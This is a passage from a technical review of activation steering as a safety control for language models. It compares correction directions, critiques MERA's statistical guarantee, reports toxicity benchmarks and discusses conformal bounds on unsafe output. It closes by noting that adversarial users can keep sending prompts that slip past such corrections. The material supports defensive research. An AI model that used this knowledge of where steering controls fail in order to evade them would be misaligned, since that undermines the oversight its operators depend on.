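To lower s by 1, LiSeCo would apply the shift (−0.5, 0.5). A text that was actually less toxic by 1 would differ by (−1, 0). If the later layers compute toxicity from x₁ alone, LiSeCo's shift has half the intended effect, and it may also make the output more formal by raising x₂. If the later layers subtract x₂ as the probe does, LiSeCo's shift has the full effect and is shorter than (−1, 0).

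Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues discussed this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, while a brain–computer interface only has to read a signal. A classifier's weights suit the second purpose. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) notes that such weights often fall on sources that carry no relevant signal and merely cancel noise. It converts them into an activation pattern, which for a single probe is

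a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each number in an activation varies and how the numbers vary together. The pattern a is the slope from a linear regression of the activation on the logit. If the logits of two texts differ by 1, the best linear estimate of the difference between their activations is a. In the example with s and n, the pattern is (1, 0). LiSeCo intervenes on activations, as the surgeon does on the brain, but it uses the probe's weights, which are suited to reading a signal, as the interface does.

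### Measuring the correction in standard deviations

Euclidean length treats a shift of 1 as equally large in every direction, even if activations vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. An alternative cost is θᵀΣ⁻¹θ. For uncorrelated numbers, this means dividing each part of the shift by that number's standard deviation, then squaring and adding. With g again the excess of the logit over its limit, the problem becomes

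minimise θᵀΣ⁻¹θ subject to w·θ ≤ −g

Write θ = Σ^½φ, where Σ^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The cost is then ‖φ‖² and the constraint is (Σ^½w)·φ ≤ −g, which is the Euclidean problem with different weights. Its solution is φ = −g Σ^½w/(wᵀΣw), and converting back gives

θ = −(g / (wᵀΣw)) Σw

This is −g times the activation pattern, so the correction shifts an activation by the typical difference between texts whose logits differ by g.

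Let Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so the two numbers are uncorrelated, with standard deviations 2 and 0.5. Let w = (0.5, 4), and suppose the logit has to fall by 4. Then ‖w‖² = 16.25, Σw = (2, 1) and wᵀΣw = 5.

| | Euclidean correction | Covariance-weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | (−0.12, −0.98) | (−1.6, −0.8) |
| Fall in logit | 4 | 4 |
| Euclidean length | 0.99 | 1.79 |
| Length in standard deviations | 1.97 | 1.79 |

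Both shifts put the probe's prediction in the safe half-space, but their directions are 56 degrees apart. The weight vector is only 7 degrees from the x₂ axis, and multiplying it by Σ magnifies that tilt because the variance of x₁ is 16 times that of x₂.

These numbers also describe a Fisher discriminant, a probe with weights w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within each class. If safe texts average (0, 0) and unsafe texts average (2, 1), the Fisher weights are (0.5, 4). The covariance-weighted correction moves along Σw, which equals the mean difference, so it takes an activation at the unsafe average to (0.4, 0.2), four-fifths of the way to the safe average. The Euclidean correction takes it to (1.88, 0.02), which brings x₂ close to its safe average but hardly changes x₁. Which shift reduces toxicity more depends on how much the later layers rely on x₁.

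For other probes, Σw and the mean difference are usually close but not identical. Σw is the covariance between the activations and the probe's logit, and the mean difference is proportional to their covariance with the label. The better the logit follows the label, the closer the two directions are. Computing Σw takes one pass over stored activations and no matrix inversion, so a LiSeCo user could try it without training anything new.

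Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) prove in *Genesis Steering* that moving along the mean difference is the shortest Euclidean route to the boundary between the classes if the activations have an elliptical distribution and the boundary is perpendicular to one of that distribution's principal axes. They call the second condition mild because the boundary can be perpendicular to any of these axes, including one along which activations vary little. But a 7-degree departure from this condition produced the 56-degree gap above.

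One could also measure a shift by how much it changes the model's predictions. For small shifts, this change grows roughly with the square of the shift's length, so a matrix M can describe it. If M is invertible, the smallest correction under this measure lies along M⁻¹w. But the measure is unsuitable on its own, because a shift that lowered the probe score without affecting the output would have size zero, and the method would choose it. A useful correction changes unsafe output and leaves other output alone, so choosing a direction requires evidence about both.

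### Where between the two directions steering works best

Sadeghi and Becker measured both effects. They built a family of directions running from a probe to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the position in the family. λ is measured in units of τ, the average variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example, moving along the Fisher weights changes x₁ by 0.125 for each unit of change in x₂. This ratio rises to 0.78 at λ = τ and 1.7 at λ = 10τ, and it is 2 for the mean difference.

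They tested 14 such directions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at one layer a little before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured the odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

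A longer push usually has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same level of side effect. Otherwise, a direction could appear more effective just because it disrupted the model more. They measured the side effect as the average change in next-word probabilities after 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the probabilities unchanged.

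The table gives the values of λ that could not be distinguished from the best one using the data, first for reading the property and then for steering. The last two columns compare the steering effect at λ = τ with that of the mean difference, and a value of 1 means the two effects are equally strong.

| | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Relative effect at λ = τ | Same, with matched texts |
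|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. The best reading directions had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference, so the mean difference would make a poor probe. No direction steered truthfulness clearly better than the mean difference, but for sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one set of reviews had a 27–56% larger effect than the mean difference on another set.

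Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the test at ten depths in each model. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and property. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered the model. The pattern also held when they rotated activations instead of adding a vector, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

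The intermediate advantage for sentiment was less robust. The main test used whole reviews for the probe but short prompts for steering. With the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. Matching the texts also produced one result in the probe's favour. On truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ steered 30% more strongly than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had lost two-thirds of its effect.

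A simple model, in which only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour, explains most of the pattern. The cosine between the probe's direction and the mean difference was 0.25–0.46, so under this assumption most of a push along the probe's direction had no effect. That direction disturbed neutral text less, which allowed pushes 1.3–1.5 times as long for the same side effect, but this was not enough to compensate. Across the 14 directions, the simple model's predictions had correlations of 0.91–1.00 with the measured effects. It underestimated several of them, particularly for sentiment and in Gemma, so movement perpendicular to the mean difference can also affect behaviour.

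These cosines also imply that a user who kept LiSeCo's threshold but switched to the mean difference would need a shift two to four times as long to reach the same probe score. A threshold that works well with the probe's direction could therefore be far too strict with the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker caution that their results concern a closed-form family of directions, not trained probes. The maximum-margin direction of a weakly penalised logistic probe need not belong to that family, while a very strong penalty turns the probe's direction into the mean difference. The ridge penalty that RAPTOR tunes for accuracy therefore also affects the direction of its corrections. For this comparison, Sadeghi and Becker also steered every input at a fixed relative strength, without a threshold. They advise checking how well a probe direction steers before using it, and LiSeCo's users have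 the same reason to do so.

### Properties that can be read but not corrected

Changing the direction helps only if some direction works. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tested steering on medical exam questions and found no direction that worked. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each question ten times and looked at wrong answers to questions it usually got right. A probe could distinguish these "overthinking" errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. A probe that distinguished them from correct answers reached 81.5% accuracy.

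Liu then tried 29 versions of linear steering on up to 1,273 test questions. They included mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and subspaces of up to five dimensions. None reliably improved accuracy. The steering was strong enough to change 38–56% of the answers in the three versions that Liu examined in detail, but in two of them it spoiled at least twice as many answers as it fixed. The same code successfully steered refusals.

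The probe's weights and the mean difference had a cosine of only 0.23–0.54, but they classified errors about equally well, and steering along either direction failed to correct them. A threshold might not have helped either. Liu let the probe control when to steer on 300 questions and found no significant improvement. The probe's confidence did not correlate with the effect of steering across questions.

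Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with the computation needed to answer the question. About 88% of the mean difference lay along a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers, and pushing along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Timing may also matter, because the signal develops mostly while the model is writing and may be a symptom of an error that has already happened. At the end of the question, before the model began answering, a probe was right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

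The probe was still useful for deciding which answers to trust. Withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest predicted reliability raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. A small neural network trained to edit the activations also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so editing could correct some of the errors. Toxicity may be easier to correct than faulty reasoning, because changing a sentence's tone doesn't require the model to find a right answer. But given Liu's results, we can't treat probe accuracy as evidence that a correction will work.

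### Strong steering and ordinary use

Even successful steering does not show that the model normally uses the direction. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examines a sparse autoencoder feature that tracks whether Gemma 2 2B recognises a name. When steered with this feature at a strength from the published work, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unfamiliar names, up from 33%. Setting the feature to a high but natural value raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error.

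They then copied values between matched prompts. "Installation" copies the value from a prompt about an unknown name into one about a known name, and "removal" does the reverse. The table shows how much of the natural difference in declined answers each swap accounted for. The mean differences are between prompts with unknown and known names.

| Direction | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
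| Mean difference, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Mean difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

For a mean difference v, Che and Li set the value of v·x by adding the shortest sufficient multiple of v. This is LiSeCo's correction with v in place of w and with equal upper and lower limits. In Llama, the mean difference could make the model decline questions but could hardly stop it from declining them. A toxicity filter resembles the second case, since it lowers a score that is too high. Other parts of the network may carry the same information or compensate for the edit. A direction that can make text more toxic may therefore not make toxic text safe, and the mean difference is no more certain to work than the probe's weights.

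The number of edits also matters. Removing a refusal direction at one layer and one token position lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45. This supports correcting many layers, as LiSeCo does, but LiSeCo leaves the prompt's earlier positions unchanged.

Very strict thresholds can produce unnatural activations, which may change the text through parts of the network that ordinary text does not activate in the same way. Results from such thresholds are therefore weak evidence about moderate ones.

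### Probe directions in a broad comparison

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making two Gemma 2 models mention one of 500 concepts in their answers. The methods included steering along a trained probe's weights and along a mean difference. An overall score from 0 to 2 combined how clearly the concept appeared with how relevant and fluent the answer was.

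For the smaller model, their comparison across languages lists only methods that raised the overall score by at least 0.1 on English prompts, which includes the mean difference but not the linear probe. But the mean difference was also weak, raising the rating for the concept's presence by 0.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for a prompt written for the concept. No activation method on either model expressed the concept more clearly than that prompt without larger side effects.

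ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it, did better than the probe, raising the concept rating by 0.68 points. This suggests that the problem is more the ordinary probe's training objective than the use of a single direction. The comparison is still an imperfect guide to LiSeCo, because the probe method steered at one layer without a threshold, and adding a concept is a different task from suppressing one.

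### When probe directions steer well

Probe directions work in some settings. LiSeCo switched the language of the output almost completely, and also made text less toxic and less negative. It corrects activations at many layers for every new token, so a direction that is only partly right can have a substantial total effect. If the direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the mean difference, each shift still moves the activation by 30% of the shift's length in the useful direction.

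Sadeghi and Becker also found cases in which the probe direction worked about as well as the mean difference. In their main sentiment test, the best direction for reading had 0.99–1.11 times the effect of the mean difference. In another experiment, they steered the models towards answering factual questions with "I don't know" or a similar reply. Among wrong answers that the models seldom repeated when asked again, the mean difference changed 44%, 30% and 18% to such a reply in Llama, Qwen and Gemma respectively. The probe direction changed 32%, 28% and 18%, so it was clearly weaker only in Llama.

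The same experiment tested using the probe to select which questions to steer and the mean difference to steer them. When both methods lost the same number of correct answers, this converted 29% of the uncertain errors in Llama, compared with 25% when every question got a weaker push. The figures were 25% and 12% in Qwen, and 17% and 15% in Gemma. Only Qwen met the criterion that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, which required keeping at least 80% of the benefit while losing no more than half as many correct answers. A simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about its first word, selected questions about as well as the probe.

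LiSeCo could do the same by keeping its probe and threshold but moving unsafe activations along Σw or the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment is similar, but its pushes had a fixed relative strength and did not stop at a probe limit. A direct test would run the original and modified versions of LiSeCo on the same prompts, adjust their thresholds until they disturbed neutral text equally, and compare how much unsafe text remained.

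## Choosing the threshold from measured outcomes

The effect of a threshold depends on the probe's calibration, the kind of text and the direction of the correction, so a user can't predict it from the number alone. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people still set steering strength by ad hoc tuning. MERA replaces this tuning with a statistical test. It keeps LiSeCo's correction formula, measures how much each of several thresholds improves the model's answers, and makes no corrections if none helps enough.

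### How MERA selects a threshold

Hedström and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. Run the model on about 3,000 labelled questions, and record its activations and its error on each one.
2. Train a probe for each layer to predict this error.
3. On a separate calibration set of N questions, measure the model's accuracy without steering and with each of K thresholds.
4. Keep the thresholds whose gain in accuracy exceeds ε + b, where ε is the smallest gain worth having and b is a margin for chance.
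5. Use the remaining threshold with the largest gain. If none remains, leave the model unsteered.

The margin is needed because the best of ten thresholds on a small sample tends to look better than it is. The printed formula is

b = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N) )

where δ is the accepted risk of a wrong selection. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If N independent values all lie between 0 and 1, their average differs from the true mean by t or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Nt²). Setting this probability to δ/K and solving for t gives b. The K risks then add up to at most δ, so with a probability of at least 1 − δ, all K estimates are within b of the truth.

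For K = 10 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.062 with 1,000 questions and 0.123 with 250. Hedström and colleagues used 210 or 250 questions with ε = 0, so with 250 questions a threshold had to produce at least 31 more correct answers. Testing 100 thresholds instead of ten would raise the margin for 250 questions only from 0.123 to 0.141, but halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

They also suggest choosing the threshold on one part of the calibration set and testing it on the rest, which removes the penalty for trying several thresholds. Splitting the 250 questions evenly would give a margin of 0.146, which is worse than using all of them without a split. An even split helps only if K, the number of thresholds tried, is greater than 2/δ, which is 200 here.

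### Two problems with the stated guarantee

The proof in the appendix assumes that each question contributes a value between 0 and 1. A gain in accuracy doesn't fit this assumption, because steering can correct a wrong answer (+1), change nothing (0) or make a right answer wrong (−1). The range is twice as wide, so the margin has to double, to 0.123 for 1,000 questions and 0.247 for 250. With the printed margin, Hoeffding's bounds on the ten risks add up to more than 1, so they provide no guarantee.

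The actual risk is usually much smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which steering changes every answer. A test that uses only the changed answers can be far more sensitive. Suppose steering corrects 20 answers out of 250 and spoils two. The gain is 0.072, which falls short of both versions of the margin. But if steering were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, the chance of 20 or more corrections among 22 changes would be about 0.00006. The allowed risk for each threshold is 0.001, so the threshold would pass this exact test with δ unchanged.

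The second problem is in the main text, which states the guarantee as

P(Δ_cal(α*) > ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here α* is the selected threshold and Δ_cal is the gain on the calibration questions. That statement is true by construction, since MERA selects only thresholds with such a gain. The appendix proves a more useful guarantee about the true mean, the expected performance on new questions from the same source. If the margin is valid, the probability that MERA selects a threshold with a true gain of ε or less is at most δ.

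### Average outcomes and individual activations

MERA's guarantee and the per-layer guarantee cover different things:

| | Per-layer guarantee | MERA's guarantee, with a valid margin |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The probe's score | The accuracy of the model's answers |
| Scope | Every corrected activation | The average over questions |
| Data needed | None | Labelled questions, drawn independently |
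| Unfamiliar text | Still holds | May fail |
| Risk of failure | None, apart from rounding | At most δ |

MERA applies the same correction, so its users get the per-layer guarantee as well as a threshold chosen from measured outcomes. The guarantee holds even for a probe with random weights, and the calibration step addresses this weakness. Such a probe would rarely improve the answers, so MERA would probably reject every threshold and leave the model unchanged.

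The guarantee applies to the average outcome, so a threshold that corrects 80 answers and spoils 15 passes easily, and the guarantee doesn't identify the 15. It also holds only for questions from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so a user who changes the prompt format or the subject has to calibrate again. Calibration took Hedström and colleagues between ten minutes and an hour for each model and task.

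### MERA's results

The experiments covered base and instruction-tuned versions of three models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The five tasks were spam detection, financial sentiment, yes/no questions about financial news, and high-school and professional questions from MMLU. Hedström and colleagues read each answer in two ways, from the probabilities at the end of the prompt and from the first valid label in the generated reply, giving 60 combinations of model, task and reading.

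Accuracy rose in 24 of the 60 cases, fell slightly in two, and stayed the same in 34, usually because no threshold had qualified. A second table in the appendix shows worse results in some places. For Gemma-2-2B on the yes/no task, it lists a loss of 4 percentage points, while the main table lists no change.

Uncalibrated methods were much more erratic. Steering along a logistic probe's weights at a fixed strength produced some of the largest gains but reduced accuracy to zero in six of the 60 combinations. With MERA's calibration, the same probe improved accuracy in six combinations and never reduced it in the main results. Even adding "Think before you answer" to the prompt reduced the instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy on spam detection by 70 percentage points.

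The largest gains need a closer look. The next table adds the reported gains to the starting accuracies, using the answers read at the end of the prompt:

| Task | Share of the commonest label | Models that improved | Their accuracy after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 67.5% | 6 of 6 | 66–69% |
| Spam | 86.4% | 3 of 6 | 89% |
| Sentiment | 55.3% | 3 of 6 | 55%, 72% and 92% |
| High-school MMLU | 30.7% | 1 of 6 | 46% |

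On the first two tasks, every improved model ended close to the score it would get by always giving the most common answer. Several models also started at exactly 10.8% on spam, and another started at 89.2%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the several models gave every message one label and the other model gave every message the opposite label. Steering may have done little more than switch the label a model gives by default. That switch would raise accuracy and so pass MERA's test, but a spam filter that gives every message the same label is useless. For tasks where some labels are much more common than others, Hedström and colleagues suggest calibrating on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

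This explanation doesn't account for every gain. The instruction-tuned Qwen model rose from 7% to 72% on sentiment, well above the 55% that a constant answer would score.

One result is also hard to reconcile with the selection rule. The instruction-tuned Gemma model started at 90% on sentiment and gained about 2 percentage points. If it did about as well on the calibration questions, no threshold could have gained the required 12.3 points, because it had only about 10 left to gain. The experiments may have used a smaller margin than the printed one.

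### MERA and dynamically scaled steering on toxicity

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) objects that Hedström and colleagues did not test MERA extensively on open-ended text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* provides such a test for toxicity and compares MERA with its own method, DSAS. DSAS takes any existing steering rule T and applies it in proportion to a probe's score h for each token:

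x′ = (1 − h)x + hT(x)

A token with a score of 0.02 gets 2% of the push, and one with a score of 0.9 gets 90%. There is no threshold and no guarantee that the new score stays within a limit. Because h sets the strength directly, its calibration matters less than its ranking of tokens, but it was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.025–0.049 on 600 held-out comments.

The researchers trained the steering and the probe on 32 sentences of each kind, then gave three models prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. For each method, they chose the strength that minimised toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. ITI pushes activations along a probe's weights by a fixed amount, and contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the mean difference.

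| Toxicity of replies (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

MERA beat ITI on all three models, so adapting the push to each activation improved on a fixed push along a probe's weights. But MERA did no better overall than CAA, which pushes every activation equally. Scaling the CAA push by the probe's score worked better still. This supports using a probe to decide when to steer and the mean difference to set the direction.

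The researchers also compared the methods over a range of strengths. In most settings, MERA had a worse trade-off between toxicity and general ability than every DSAS combination. The exception was Gemma, where MERA's trade-off between toxicity and MMLU accuracy was comparable to that of ITI with DSAS.

These results concern MERA's correction but not its way of choosing a threshold, because the researchers varied the threshold by hand and never ran the calibration test. MERA and LiSeCo use the same correction, so the comparison is also indirect evidence about LiSeCo.

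A later method, *GAPS* (2026), determines separately for each number in the activation whether to steer it. It reduced Gemma-3's toxicity from 6.52% to 0.48% at a matched loss of general ability, but it also lacks a statistical bound on the remaining toxicity.

### Bounding unnecessary corrections

Statistical risk control methods could supply such a bound. They use a calibration sample to choose a setting whose error rate on new cases will stay below a stated level, without assuming anything about how the data are distributed. Few of them apply to activation steering.

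RADIANT, introduced in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), edits activations, but its probability statement is about the probe's predictions. It seeks the smallest change to the whole distribution of flagged activations that puts at least a share 1 − γ of them on the probe's safe side. For normally distributed activations and γ = 0.05, the average logit has to be 1.64 standard deviations inside the boundary. This guarantee is weaker than LiSeCo's per-layer guarantee, which assumes no distribution. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues tune the number of standard deviations by experiment. They correct only one layer, because earlier corrections change the activations that probes at later layers receive.

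In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) bound an error rate in the generated text. They train a small neural network on the model's activations to predict the probability that the finished reply will be safe. During generation, the program draws a candidate token and rejects it if the predicted probability is below a threshold c. If every candidate in a batch fails, the program uses the one with the highest predicted probability.

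Their guarantee limits unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to replies that would have been safe anyway. If the network's predictions were exactly right and every prompt led to a safe reply with probability q, the share of safe replies affected would be at most

(c/(1−c)) × ((1−q)/q)

With c = 0.5 and q = 0.9, this is 11%. Because real predictions contain errors, Einbinder and colleagues chose c using held-out safe replies. The measured rate then closely followed the target. In one set of tests on three datasets, the share of harmless replies rose from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. The permitted rates of unnecessary intervention were high, at 45%, 85% and 65%.

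The same idea would work for LiSeCo. A user could generate replies without steering, keep the m safe ones and record each one's highest probe score across all tokens and controlled layers. LiSeCo leaves a reply unchanged if this maximum is within the threshold and intervenes otherwise. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a similar maximum, the highest predicted risk of a spill along a robot's planned path.

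The user then sorts the m maxima and sets the threshold to the one in position

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For m = 199 and α = 0.1, this is the 180th smallest. LiSeCo would then alter at most 10% of new safe replies on average, provided that they come from the same source as the calibration replies. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies this rule to robot models steered by language, so that among the cases where steering would do harm, the system wrongly allows it at most a share α of the time.

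### Bounding the unsafe text that remains

Limiting unsafe text is harder because a user can't tell from unsteered replies what the model will write after a correction, so the model has to generate new text for every threshold.

The simplest form of conformal risk control also needs an assumption that steering may break. As *CARE* (2026) sets out the theorem, each example has a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the setting becomes stricter. One chooses the least strict setting for which

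(total loss on n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α. With LiSeCo, a stricter threshold can make an individual reply worse, as in the two-dimensional counterexample where the output's logit was 3x₂ − x₁.

Learn Then Test avoids this assumption by testing each threshold separately and correcting for the number of tests, much as MERA does. The correction matters because bounds that individually hold at a risk of 0.1 can jointly guarantee only 0.17, as in an example from *IntroConformal* (2026), which limits false claims about images. CARE instead tests its settings in a fixed order, which lets each test use the full δ if the user decides the order in advance and stops at the first failure.

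A limit on unsafe text needs a matching limit on lost quality, because a steered model could meet any toxicity limit by writing gibberish. *Conf-Guard* (2026) points out that a classifier can similarly meet a conformal guarantee trivially by including every possible label in its answer. The user would have to set both limits, such as an unsafe rate below 1% and a loss of at most 2 percentage points on a general knowledge test, and test both on held-out data.

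### Rare and severe failures

MERA's margin is far too wide for rare failures. Suppose a user wants 99% confidence that at most one reply in 1,000 is unsafe. Even if no calibration reply is unsafe, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 million replies for a single threshold. In the same case, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities, requires 4,603 replies, or 6,905 if the user tests ten thresholds. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses this bound to choose the threshold on a logistic classifier, though not for steering.

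The replies must also be independent. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets thresholds for the actions of AI agents, warns that several items from one episode may be correlated, so counting them separately overstates the sample size. Similarly, five replies to the same prompt provide less information than replies to five different prompts.

A method can have a low overall failure rate and still fail to stop the worst text. If one prompt in 1,000 leads to severely harmful text, a method that never prevents it has a severe failure rate of only 0.1% across all prompts. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on medical image classifiers, therefore measures harmful errors among severe cases only, and refuses to certify a system that fails this test. For LiSeCo, the corresponding measure is the share of replies that would be severely harmful without correction and remain so after it.

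Estimating that share takes many severe cases. To show with 99% confidence that at most 5% remain, a user needs to test 90 severe cases and see no failures. If one in 1,000 ordinary prompts leads to a severe case, finding 90 requires screening about 90,000 prompts. Cheng and Amo Alonso's toxicity comparison had 80 to 93 suitable prompts per model, so even with no failures the upper bound would have been about 5%. Those prompts also led to toxic text of any degree, not only severe cases.

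Different harms may also need different limits. Beyond Aggregate Risk gives each category its own threshold and risk budget, and pools high-risk categories that have too little data to certify separately. A LiSeCo user could do the same for threats, slurs and instructions for violence, but would need a probe or threshold for each and enough examples to test each one.

Deliberately collecting dangerous prompts would reduce the screening, but the bound would then apply only to prompts like those collected. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that conformal methods control risk only on average over inputs. Someone trying to provoke harmful text does not pick prompts at random and can keep sending the few that get past the corrections.
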